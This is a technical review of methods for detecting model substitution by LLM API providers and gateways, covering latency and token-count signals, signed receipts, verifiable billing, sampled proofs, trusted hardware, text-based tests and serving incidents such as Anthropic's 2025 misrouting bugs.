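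The input-token count gives some evidence against a substitute from another model family. If the tokenizer had changed at turn 14, the count for the 16,400 tokens of earlier text would have shifted by about 230 or 720 tokens, based on the average differences *AlienLM* reports. The table shows an increase of exactly 800, as on every other turn. The substitute could still use the same tokenizer, or the provider could be calculating the count for the claimed model.

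A move to another machine can cause both the new fingerprint and the empty cache, so the two signs are not independent evidence of substitution. Suppose an honest service makes such a move on one turn in 200, so that about 11% of 25-turn conversations contain one. If a mid-conversation substitution produces both signs 90% of the time, the pair is about eight times as likely under substitution as under honest service. Treating the signs as independent would give a ratio of 63.

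A cached-token count that stays high also proves little. OpenAI explains that the minimum lifetime of a cache entry determines whether a request qualifies for the lower price, but does not guarantee that the model reuses the stored results. The count is therefore partly a billing figure, and could stay high even if a machine had to process the whole conversation again.

### A gateway update that emptied the cache

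The LiteLLM update that hid errors on Bedrock also damaged caching. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had begun adding system messages during conversations, about once every three turns. LiteLLM moved each one to the start of the request. Everything after it no longer matched the cached text, so Bedrock had to process it again.

In the sessions customers reported, the share of input served from the cache fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. The answers remained correct. Wang and colleagues released a fix on July 10, 2026, six days after the faulty version, and a customer confirmed a full recovery three days later.

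Wang and colleagues reproduced the caching problem with Bedrock, traced it to a change in their gateway code and saw caching recover when they reversed the change. This is the strongest evidence against model substitution, which a customer might have suspected from the bill and the cached-token counts alone. The gateway change was enough to explain the problem, so they didn't need to know which weights Bedrock had loaded.

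### Anthropic's misrouted requests

In other cases, only the host can find the cause. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, and Anthropic traced the complaints to three bugs. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), one bug mistakenly sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version of the service that would accept prompts of up to a million tokens.

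The share of requests that were misrouted varied greatly by date and by the company customers bought access through. The last column shows how many requests a user would have had to send for a 90% chance of getting at least one misrouted answer, assuming each request was misrouted independently of the others.

| Service | Share misrouted | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when the bug began | 0.8% | About 290 |
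| Anthropic, worst hour on August 31 | 16% | 14 |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | About 1,280 |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Below 0.0004% | More than 575,000 |

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. Once a request had reached the wrong server, later requests in the conversation tended to go there too. Some users therefore saw a series of poor answers while others saw none, and their conflicting reports could both be accurate.

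Users could not have worked out from their own logs what share of requests was misrouted, because they didn't know how many requests Anthropic had received in total, and a poor answer could have had another cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that a second bug corrupted some of Sonnet 4's output from August 25 to September 2, a period that includes the worst hour of misrouting. The returned model name could not have helped either, because Sonnet 4 was the model customers had requested.

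Anthropic had trouble finding the causes even with access to the servers. In the blog post *Anthropic*, Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. On September 12, more than a month after the misrouting began, Anthropic reported in its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes.

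The percentages come only from Anthropic's records, but they are fairly credible because the admission embarrassed the company. Anthropic also stated that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders have less reason to rely on that statement because it favors the company and they can't check it.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes a similar case from that year, in which three product changes affected different users at different times. One changed how much the model reasoned. The weights stayed the same, so a host that logged only which weights it served would have found nothing wrong. To explain such complaints, a log also has to include the reasoning effort and other settings.

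Both disclosures are evidence that hosts can make undetected serving mistakes. Neither reports that another model answered customers' requests, and they do not show how often hosts substitute models.

### Signed receipts

Ordinary logs are weak evidence in a dispute because whoever keeps them can edit them. A digital signature makes later edits detectable. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signed data has not changed.

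In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes adding signed receipts to existing APIs. The signer hashes the request and the response, then signs the two hashes together. The customer recomputes both hashes and checks the signature. The signed response includes the model name and usage record, so a provider could not later deny having reported them. AEX covers only the response body, not headers such as the processing time.

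For a streamed answer, AEX links the pieces in a chain:

chain(i) = hash(chain(i − 1) + H(i))

H(i) is a hash of piece i and its position in the stream, and the plus sign means joining two strings. The chain starts from the hash of the request. If anyone changes, removes or reorders a piece, the final value no longer matches the signed one.

A gateway may have good reasons to edit a request or an answer, such as removing personal information. AEX allows trusted gateways to sign a record of each change. The customer can then follow the chain of signatures from the host's original answer to the one that arrived, but may not see the original text.

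Checking a receipt took a median of 0.5 milliseconds for an ordinary answer and 1.5 milliseconds for a stream that a gateway had altered. Guan measured these times on a single computer with a simulator in place of the model, running each of five setups 20 times. The results suggest that the cryptography takes little time, but do not show how AEX would perform on a busy commercial service.

Guan states that AEX does not prove which weights ran or that the provider added no hidden prompt. A provider that served Gemma under the name Llama could sign a receipt with the false name. The receipt would help a customer who later proved the substitution by other means, because the provider could not blame the gateway for the name. If only the gateway signs, the customer has no such evidence about the provider.

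### Verifiable bills

A bill can be wrong even when every receipt is genuine. Suppose an AI agent makes two calls through a gateway, one costing 2 cents and the other 10. The gateway submits the 10-cent receipt twice and omits the 2-cent one, so the customer pays 20 cents instead of 12. Both submitted receipts have valid signatures, and they add up to the amount charged.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces TokenProv, which is designed to catch this. The customer first signs a policy that specifies the permitted models and limits calls and spending. Each time a call passes from the agent's software to the gateway, or from the gateway to the host, both sides sign a record of the handoff. An auditor then checks that every call the host accepted has exactly one receipt. In the example, the host could submit its copy of the record for the missing 2-cent call.

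The auditor also recalculates the bill:

correct bill = charges for all billable calls + permitted fees

The bill passes only if this total equals both the amount settled and the amount shown to the customer. Verifying the token counts themselves requires the host to supply a cryptographic proof or a statement from trusted hardware that ties the counts to the actual run.

With signed receipts alone, TokenProv's throughput on five models was 94.4% to 107.4% of normal. Values above 100% presumably reflect random variation, since the extra work can't make a model faster. TokenProv added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request. Proofs take longer, but the host can commit to the necessary data during the call and produce the proof later. In a test with eight calls, this reduced the delay from 1.2 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds, though the host still had to produce the proofs if an auditor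 asked for them.

The auditor rejected all 1,600 attacks that Du and colleagues tried. Their guarantee applies only to calls for which the auditor holds signed evidence, so if the gateway and host both withhold the record of a call, the auditor may not know it took place. The throughput figures come from the version with signed receipts, in which a host could still sign a false model name or token count.

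### Proving a random sample of answers

A proof that the right model produced an answer would be much stronger than a signed statement, but creating one for every request is too slow. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the provider create proofs for only a small random sample of requests.

The provider first publishes a hash that commits it to a full-precision model without revealing the weights. For each answer, it stores the scores used to choose each token and sends the customer a commitment to them. An auditor sends requests that look like ordinary traffic and asks for a proof after receiving an answer, when the provider can no longer change which model it used.

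Honest hardware does not reproduce a calculation exactly, so the proof can't require identical scores. Instead, the full-precision model follows the same sequence of tokens, and the proof reports how far its scores are from the stored ones at each step. IMMACULATE flags an answer if the following share is too high:

share = tokens with a distance above a set limit / all tokens in the answer

For Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 on 0.017% of tokens when the model itself ran at 16-bit precision. This rose to 1.7% for an 8-bit copy and 11% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The test flagged between 42% and 99% of answers from substitute models, depending on the models and the type of question, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from 8-bit copies.

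Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests. They suggest 3,000 audits a day and an alarm if more than three answers fail. If the provider substituted a smaller model on only 1% of requests, a test that flags 42% of substituted answers should produce about 13 failures a day, so the alarm would almost certainly go off. If it substituted an 8-bit copy at the same rate and 1.3% of the copy's answers were flagged, the chance of an alarm would be less than 0.1% a day.

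Storing the scores reduced throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. A proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, so 3,000 proofs need as much running time as 1.2 to 2.7 million answers. That is a small addition for a provider with a billion requests a day, but for a host with 100,000 it would exceed the time spent answering all its customers' requests.

According to its abstract, IMMACULATE works without trusted hardware, but the prototype ran its proofs inside a protected area of a processor. A purely cryptographic version would not need this hardware but would take much more computation. Guo and colleagues had too few honest answers to measure the false-alarm rate directly, so they estimated it at less than one in 100,000 by extrapolating from the most extreme results.

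The initial commitment binds the provider to one set of weights but doesn't show that they belong to the advertised model. If the model is open, an auditor could compare the commitment with one computed from the published weights, but the developer of a closed model would have to confirm the commitment.

### Trusted hardware

Some chips can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner can't alter. The chip computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. If the hash covers the weights, a customer can check which model the program loaded by comparing the signed hash with the expected one.

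This protection is fairly cheap on recent NVIDIA chips. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one H100 with and without it:

| Measurement | Simultaneous requests | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms |
| Throughput | 1 | 117 tokens per second | 99 tokens per second |
| Throughput | 64 | 971 tokens per second | 943 tokens per second |

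Throughput loss fell from 15% with one request to 3% with 64, a load closer to normal commercial use. The test used one small model on a single chip, so it didn't measure the overhead of protecting communication between chips, which large models require.

The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and know which hash to expect. Cai and colleagues conclude that the serving software would need to be open source so others can inspect it and compute its hash. The customer also needs proof that the protected program answered their particular request. Otherwise, a provider could show every customer one properly measured server but send most requests to another. Guan suggests combining the two methods by having the protected program sign an AEX receipt for each answer.

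Few services could offer verification by trusted hardware for all their traffic today. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, according to InfoQ, and NVIDIA's protection covers only NVIDIA chips. Even a correct measurement would not rule out every fault. The third bug in Anthropic's 2025 incident came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip. Trusted hardware could have confirmed that the intended program and weights were running even while the program selected the wrong tokens.

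## What the extra signals add to evidence from the text

Few providers offer proofs or trusted hardware, but any customer can test the text of the answers. Latency, token counts and metadata are therefore useful to the extent that they add information about the model that the text lacks.

### Information beyond the text

Let M be the model that answered, T the text, and L another signal, such as latency. Information theory divides what T and L reveal together into two parts:

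I(M; T, L) = I(M; T) + I(M; L | T)

I(M; T) is the average number of bits by which reading the text reduces uncertainty about the model. I(M; L | T) is the average further reduction from L after an auditor has read the text, so it measures what L adds. It can be zero but never negative, and it usually differs from the reduction from L alone.

Suppose the claimed model and a substitute are equally likely to have answered, so there is one bit of uncertainty about which one did. A text test flags 80% of answers from the substitute and 10% of answers from the claimed model, while a latency test flags 60% and 10%, respectively. Alone, the text result provides 0.40 bits of information and the latency result provides 0.21. Together they provide 0.51, so latency adds 0.11 bits to the text result, about half of what it provides alone.

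This example assumes that the two results are independent once the model is known. In that case, their likelihood ratios multiply. A text flag is eight times as likely under substitution and a latency flag six times, so both flags together are 48 times as likely. In general, the ratio for latency has to take the text into account:

combined ratio = [P(T | substitute) / P(T | claimed)] × [P(L | T, substitute) / P(L | T, claimed)]

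Multiplying the likelihood ratios from the text and the response time fails mainly because both depend on answer length. Suppose both models write 50 tokens per second, but the substitute tends to write shorter answers and is five times as likely to produce one of 100 tokens. That answer takes two seconds, so the substitute is also five times as likely to produce a two-second response. Multiplying the ratios gives 25, but the correct figure is 5, because the token count already determines the response time.

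The opposite mistake is to dismiss a signal because it can't distinguish the models on its own. If the substitute writes twice as many tokens at twice the speed, total response times are the same for both models, but dividing the length of the answer by the response time shows the doubled speed.

Measuring time per token removes most of this overlap, though the content of the answer can still affect the timing. Pouryousef and colleagues held the model fixed and used encrypted traffic to guess which of six kinds of prompt a user had sent, such as a summary or a coding task. They were right 76.7% of the time on average. Their experiments on identifying models did not give the classifier the text, so the results do not measure I(M; L | T). To measure it, an auditor should compare speeds on the same prompts and on answers of similar length.

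### What text tests can already detect

API-TAIL, the test by Mei and colleagues, is a demanding benchmark for partial substitution. It works only for open models, because the auditor needs the claimed model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer is. The exact score is:

z = (surprisal of the answer − surprisal expected from the claimed model) / standard deviation

Honest hosts can produce different scores for the same model because they choose different temperatures, exclude different numbers of unlikely tokens, penalize repetition to different degrees and sometimes add a system prompt. These choices tend to shift a whole batch of answers, whereas a substitute that handles 10% of requests makes a few answers stand out. API-TAIL therefore finds the temperature at which the scores in the batch average roughly zero before it counts the outliers.

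In the hardest of the four main settings, API-TAIL flags an endpoint if more than 7 of 200 answers score above 3. About 20 of the answers come from the substitute at a rate of 10%, so many of them have to stand out. These are the results for all four settings:

| Claimed model | Maximum answer length | Substitute | Power at ε = 0.1, 200 requests | Highest false-alarm rate at an honest endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
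| Qwen3.8-27B | 30 tokens | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.33 | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 400 tokens | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.69 | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 30 tokens | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 400 tokens | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 1.00 | 6.9% |

The test must allow for honest variation. With a fixed temperature, its power falls to zero in three of the four settings. When Mei and colleagues left repetition and similar penalties out of the legitimate configurations, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits with short answers. The false-alarm rates in the table are fairly convincing because they come from 26 real endpoints whose exact settings Mei and colleagues did not know.

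Zhang, Zhang and Qin developed IRIS, which tests closed models using only the returned text. It prompts an endpoint for random digits or strings, which models generate with different biases, and scores each answer with a classifier trained on 179 features of those strings. They tested it on mixtures of real answers from pairs of models available through OpenRouter. At ε = 0.3, 80 requests gave an average power of 0.85 with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. Power was still 0.78 when the classifier had not been trained on the substitute model.

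IRIS's average power of 0.85 covers only 218 of the 272 model pairs. Zhang, Zhang and Qin excluded the other 54 because the models were too hard to tell apart, in some cases because they were close relatives. If IRIS detected no substitutions in those 54 pairs, its average power over all 272 would be 0.68. The exclusion matters because a close relative is a natural choice for a provider that wants to avoid detection.

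### Would latency improve these tests?

Latency is unlikely to help with API-TAIL's hardest case. The substitute, Qwen3.6-27B, is an older release of the same size as the claimed model, so the bandwidth estimate gives both the same decode speed. When the substitute's answers came from the developer's own platform and could be up to 400 tokens long, API-TAIL never detected more than 7% of substitutions, even with 400 requests and a substitution rate of 25%.

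Latency should help more with a smaller substitute, but text tests already detect those fairly well. API-TAIL detected Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative of the claimed Qwen model, in 83% of trials with short answers at ε = 0.1. If that substitute were one standard deviation faster, the test on average latency would detect it 41% of the time with 200 requests. Flagging the service whenever either test did would then detect about 90% of substitutions, assuming the tests miss independently. Adding the latency test would also raise the false alarm rate by up to five percentage points.

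That estimate assumes independent response times. If consecutive times have a correlation of 0.8, the power of the latency test falls to 12% and the combined power falls to 85%. Doubling the number of text requests to 400 raises API-TAIL's power to 98%. A 200-request audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges.

Detecting quantization is a more promising use of latency. API-TAIL almost never flagged hosts that advertised 4-bit weights when answers were short. Such weights can make a model much faster, although Chen found that the gain depends on the software. The customer would still have to rule out an upgrade as the cause of any speedup.

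### Ten gateways and five signals

Lin and colleagues collected text, latency, system fingerprints, cached-token counts and bills from the same ten gateways. Their tool, GateScope, sends 55 questions on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, recent events and geography, five times each. The model must list its reasoning steps and final answer in a fixed format. GateScope measures features such as whether the answer is correct and the number and length of the steps.

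Each of 24 models has its own yes-or-no classifier for whether an answer looks like that model's, so an answer can match none of them. In a trial with five models new to the classifiers, the classifiers matched none of the five to a known model.

The latency figures come from the same kind of repeated questions. The fingerprints, cached tokens and bills come from a 25-turn conversation that GateScope also ran five times. The table shows the GPT-4o results, with the anonymous gateways numbered from best text match to worst. Latency variation is the standard deviation of latency on mathematics questions divided by the average.

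| Service | Answers matching GPT-4o | Latency variation | Fingerprints | Input from cache | Billing gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official API | 98% | 0.63 | 1 | 48.7% | 0% |
| Gateway 1 | 95% | 0.42 | 2 | 23.5% | 0% |
| Gateway 2 | 93% | 0.92 | 1 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Gateway 3 | 91% | 0.58 | 2 | 18.2% | 0% |
| Gateway 4 | 90% | 0.50 | 2 | 0% | +62.8% |
| Gateway 5 | 88% | 0.25 | 1 | 34.7% | +7.6% |
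| Gateway 6 | 86% | 0.57 | 2 | 32.5% | 0% |
| Gateway 7 | 82% | 0.60 | 2 | 19.3% | 0% |
| Gateway 8 | 76% | 0.66 | 2 | 12.8% | 0% |
| Gateway 9 | 62% | 0.68 | 4 | 4.2% | 0% |
| Gateway 10 | 47% | 1.10 | 2 | 15.7% | 0% |

Billing gaps did not identify the gateways with poor text matches. Gateways 4 and 5 charged more than their published prices implied, yet 90% and 88% of their answers matched GPT-4o. Gateways 9 and 10 had the worst matches but billed exactly as expected.

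Gateway 9 stood out in both its fingerprints and its cached tokens, returning four fingerprints and taking only 4.2% of its input from the cache. It also did badly on GateScope's test of recalling facts from earlier in the conversation. By the last turn, it passed in two of five conversations, while the official API passed in all five. Lin and colleagues suggest that gateway 9 may have switched models or silently dropped part of the conversation. Dropped text could also explain the low cache rate.

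Neither signal distinguished gateway 10 from the others, because both its fingerprints were typical. Gateway 4 reported no cached tokens but matched on 90% of answers.

Latency variation was highest at gateway 10, as expected if variation indicates substitution, but second highest at gateway 2, where 93% of answers matched. At gateway 9, it was close to the official API's. The recorded times include up to 15 retries and the pauses between them, so high variation may only mean that more requests failed. Gateways can also retry requests without telling the customer. Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of the 17 shadow APIs they studied used open-source gateway software that supports automatic retries.

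The gateways' ranking by text match has a correlation of 0.53 with their ranking by steadiness of latency, and 0.44 with their ranking by cache rate. Neither correlation is significant at the 5% level, which requires a rank correlation of about 0.65 when there are only ten gateways.

Lin and colleagues did not know which models the gateways ran, so text match is the only standard in the table for judging these signals. Even a perfect correlation would not show that they add anything to the text, since a signal that always agreed with text match would be redundant. If a signal exposed a substitution that the text had missed, it would look like a false alarm.

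The match percentages do not show which gateways substituted models either, because hidden instructions or changed settings could lower the percentages without a change of model. If every unmatched answer came from a substitute that never resembled GPT-4o, the substitution rate would be about 52% at gateway 10 and 8% at gateway 4.

### A problem with the latency figures

GateScope's published latencies have a pattern that independent measurements would be very unlikely to produce. For GPT-4o on mathematics questions, the slowest response took about 45.6 times as long as the fastest at the official API and every gateway. The corresponding ratio was about 9.05 for science, 6.0 for recent events and 8.2 for geography. A maximum depends on a single unusually slow request, so it should vary widely between gateways.

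The rest of the distribution follows the same pattern:

| GPT-4o, mathematics questions | Fastest | Median | 90th percentile | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official API | 2.67 s | 5.57 s | 10.21 s | 121.84 s |
| Gateway 10 | 5.99 s | 12.49 s | 22.90 s | 273.38 s |
| Gateway 10 / official | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Gateway 5 | 1.33 s | 2.78 s | 5.09 s | 60.92 s |
| Gateway 5 / official | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

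Every gateway's figures equal the official ones multiplied by a constant, apart from rounding. The same is true of the other four models with published latencies. When GPT-4o is asked geography questions, three gateways match the official API's figures to a hundredth of a second.

Retries cannot explain this, because they delay some requests and not others. The latency variation figures don't fit either, because multiplying every response time by a constant would leave the variation unchanged, and it ranges from 0.25 to 1.10 across the gateways. The higher a gateway's multiplier in the table, the higher its variation.

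Lin and colleagues may have calculated the gateway figures from the official ones, perhaps to adjust for a difference in conditions, but the paper describes no such step. Its appendix covers timeouts, retries and the spacing of requests, none of which would produce this pattern. Unless a better explanation emerges, the latency table is not evidence for or against latency as a sign of substitution.

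The cache figures also conflict. At gateway 3, cached tokens make up 18.2% of the input in the conversation results but 2.6% in the billing results, although both describe the same 25-turn conversation. Lin and colleagues set the count to zero when a gateway gave no discount, which may explain the zeros in the billing results but would not explain the 2.6%.

These problems don't directly affect the text results, which come from classifiers that Lin and colleagues checked against official APIs. But they make the comparison between signals less reliable, and someone would need to repeat the latency measurements before using them to judge what latency adds.

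### What a token surplus is worth

Parikh's audit of OpenRouter endpoints provides enough data for a rough likelihood ratio. All four mismatched endpoints had a surplus of input tokens, and so did 15 of the 91 matching endpoints that Parikh could compare with other providers:

likelihood ratio = (4/4) / (15/91) ≈ 6.1

Suppose 1% of endpoints serve answers that don't match the claimed model. Without the token count, the odds of a mismatch are 1 to 99. A surplus raises them to 6.1 to 99, a probability of about 6%, so an endpoint with a surplus is still much more likely to match than not.

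With only four mismatches, the 95% interval for the share of mismatched endpoints with a surplus runs from 40% to 100%. If the true share were 40%, the likelihood ratio would be 2.4, and a surplus would raise the probability of a mismatch from 1% to only 2.4%.

The ratio also measures how well a surplus predicts the result of the text test, not substitution itself, because that test determined which endpoints counted as mismatches. Parikh confirmed only one of the four, the Llama 4 Maverick endpoint, as another model, so a ratio based on confirmed substitutions would be almost meaningless.

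Multiplying the evidence from the text by 6.1 would be a mistake, because the token count and the answers are not independent and an auditor could count the same cause twice. An added system prompt can raise the token count and change the answers at the same time, as it did in the false alarms that Wang and colleagues produced with methods that compete with AgentProv.

A factor of six would have made little difference for the Maverick endpoint, because the answers to an average question were about 1,100 times as likely under Gemma 4's profile as under Maverick's. For the DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoint, which remains unresolved, the corresponding ratio in favor of another model was only 1.3.

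Over 96 questions, even a factor of 1.3 per question compounds to more than ten billion. This calculation assumes that the questions are independent and compares only the models in Parikh's database, each answering as it normally does. It leaves out the possibility that DeepSeek V4 Flash with a hidden prompt would explain the answers better. Token counts can help test that possibility, though they add little to the numerical comparison between models.

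### Explaining a text alarm

Text tests that check whether two endpoints behave identically often flag endpoints that appear to run the right model. IRIS could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open model, and Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute the differences to quantization and to the low-level software that performs the calculations. Parikh compared the answers from each of 96 endpoints with those from other providers of the same model and found that 22 endpoints differed significantly, but 18 of the 22 resembled the claimed model more than any other. Another endpoint openly adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones.

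Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, found the same problem with a test in which a model repeatedly chooses from a short list of letters, numbers or colors. The test compares how often the suspect and reference endpoints make each choice. A change in settings alone could make the test reject an endpoint that was serving the right model. Miao and colleagues conclude that such a test cannot show whether a difference comes from another model, an added search tool or some other change in the service.

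Input-token counts can separate some of these explanations. In an invented example, 1% of endpoints substitute a model, and 10% of the honest ones add a system prompt. The text test flags 90% of substitutes, 60% of honest endpoints with an added prompt and 5% of the other honest endpoints. The probability that a flagged endpoint is a substitute is only 8%.

The auditor then compares input-token counts across many messages. Suppose the three kinds of endpoint produce each pattern with these probabilities:

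| Pattern of input counts | Substitute | Honest, added prompt | Honest, no added prompt | Probability of substitution after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 20% | 0% | 97% | 4% |
| Constant surplus | 20% | 99% | 2% | 3% |
| Difference that varies with the text | 60% | 1% | 1% | 84% |

A constant surplus lowers the probability of substitution from 8% to 3%, because an added prompt now explains the text test's alarm. The surplus's likelihood ratio of 6.1 would raise the probability if the auditor didn't already know the result of the text test. A difference that varies with the text raises the probability to 84%, since an added prompt would rarely produce it. The actual probabilities will differ between markets.

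Output-token counts can explain other alarms by showing whether an endpoint used reasoning. In Parikh's audit, 11 of 15 DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoints reasoned on at least 99% of requests, three never did, and one did on 38%. The same weights can give different answers with and without reasoning, so an auditor should compare endpoints that use the same reasoning setting.

Latency is less useful at this stage because many changes affect it. Zhang and colleagues treat differences in latency and metadata as signs that a shadow API does not reproduce the official service, but they do not use them to identify the model behind the API.

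### Choosing what to test, and when

Token counts can also help an auditor decide which endpoints to test first. If Parikh had run the one-word questions only on the 19 endpoints with a surplus, the audit would still have found all four mismatches with a fifth of the requests. This approach may not work as well elsewhere, because a substitute with the claimed model's tokenizer and template produces no surplus.

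The saving would also have been small, since the whole audit cost $7.20. Miao and colleagues estimate that running their test with 250 requests costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models in their cost analysis. At these prices, an auditor can usually afford to test every endpoint. Screening is more valuable before expensive tests, such as the reasoning audits that would have cost more than $10 for Claude Fable 5.2.

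The extra signals may be more useful for deciding when to run a test. Suppose a provider substitutes a model on every request during the two busiest hours of the day and never at other times. An auditor who spreads 200 requests evenly over the day sends about 17 during those hours, so the substitute answers only about 8% of the test. If the auditor instead notices an unusual change in latency or token counts during the busy hours and immediately sends all 200 requests, the substitute answers all of them.

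A change in latency can be a useful trigger for a text test even if it can't distinguish substitution from a queue or a hardware upgrade. A false trigger leads only to one inexpensive text test, whereas treating the latency change as proof could lead to a false accusation. The auditor should still count the triggered tests and adjust the false-alarm rate for them. The auditor also needs to run routine tests at random times, because a substitute may leave latency and token counts unchanged.

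### Corroborating a named substitute

Extra signals are most persuasive when the text already suggests a particular substitute. The auditor can then check whether token counts on new messages match that model's, as they did for Gemma 4 in Parikh's audit.

Using the text to choose a candidate model before checking the token counts reduces the risk of a coincidental match. For example, a wrong model might have a 2% chance of matching the counts on three messages. That is the risk of a false match if the auditor checks only the model that the text suggested. If the auditor instead compares the counts with 94 models, and their matches are independent, the chance that at least one wrong model fits is about 85%. Longer and more varied messages would reduce both figures.

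The comparison also has to include the claimed model. If it has the same tokenizer and template as the suspected substitute, as with the two Mistral releases, matching token counts don't help tell the two apart.

Latency can similarly support the claim that a particular model is the substitute, but only if the auditor can predict that model's speed. This works best when the host openly sells both models. If the endpoint sold as the larger model always speeds up and slows down with the smaller model's endpoint, and both produce tokens at the same rate on the same prompts, the host may be running the smaller model for both. But the larger model could also run at that speed on more chips, so the auditor would still need evidence from the text to tell which model is running.
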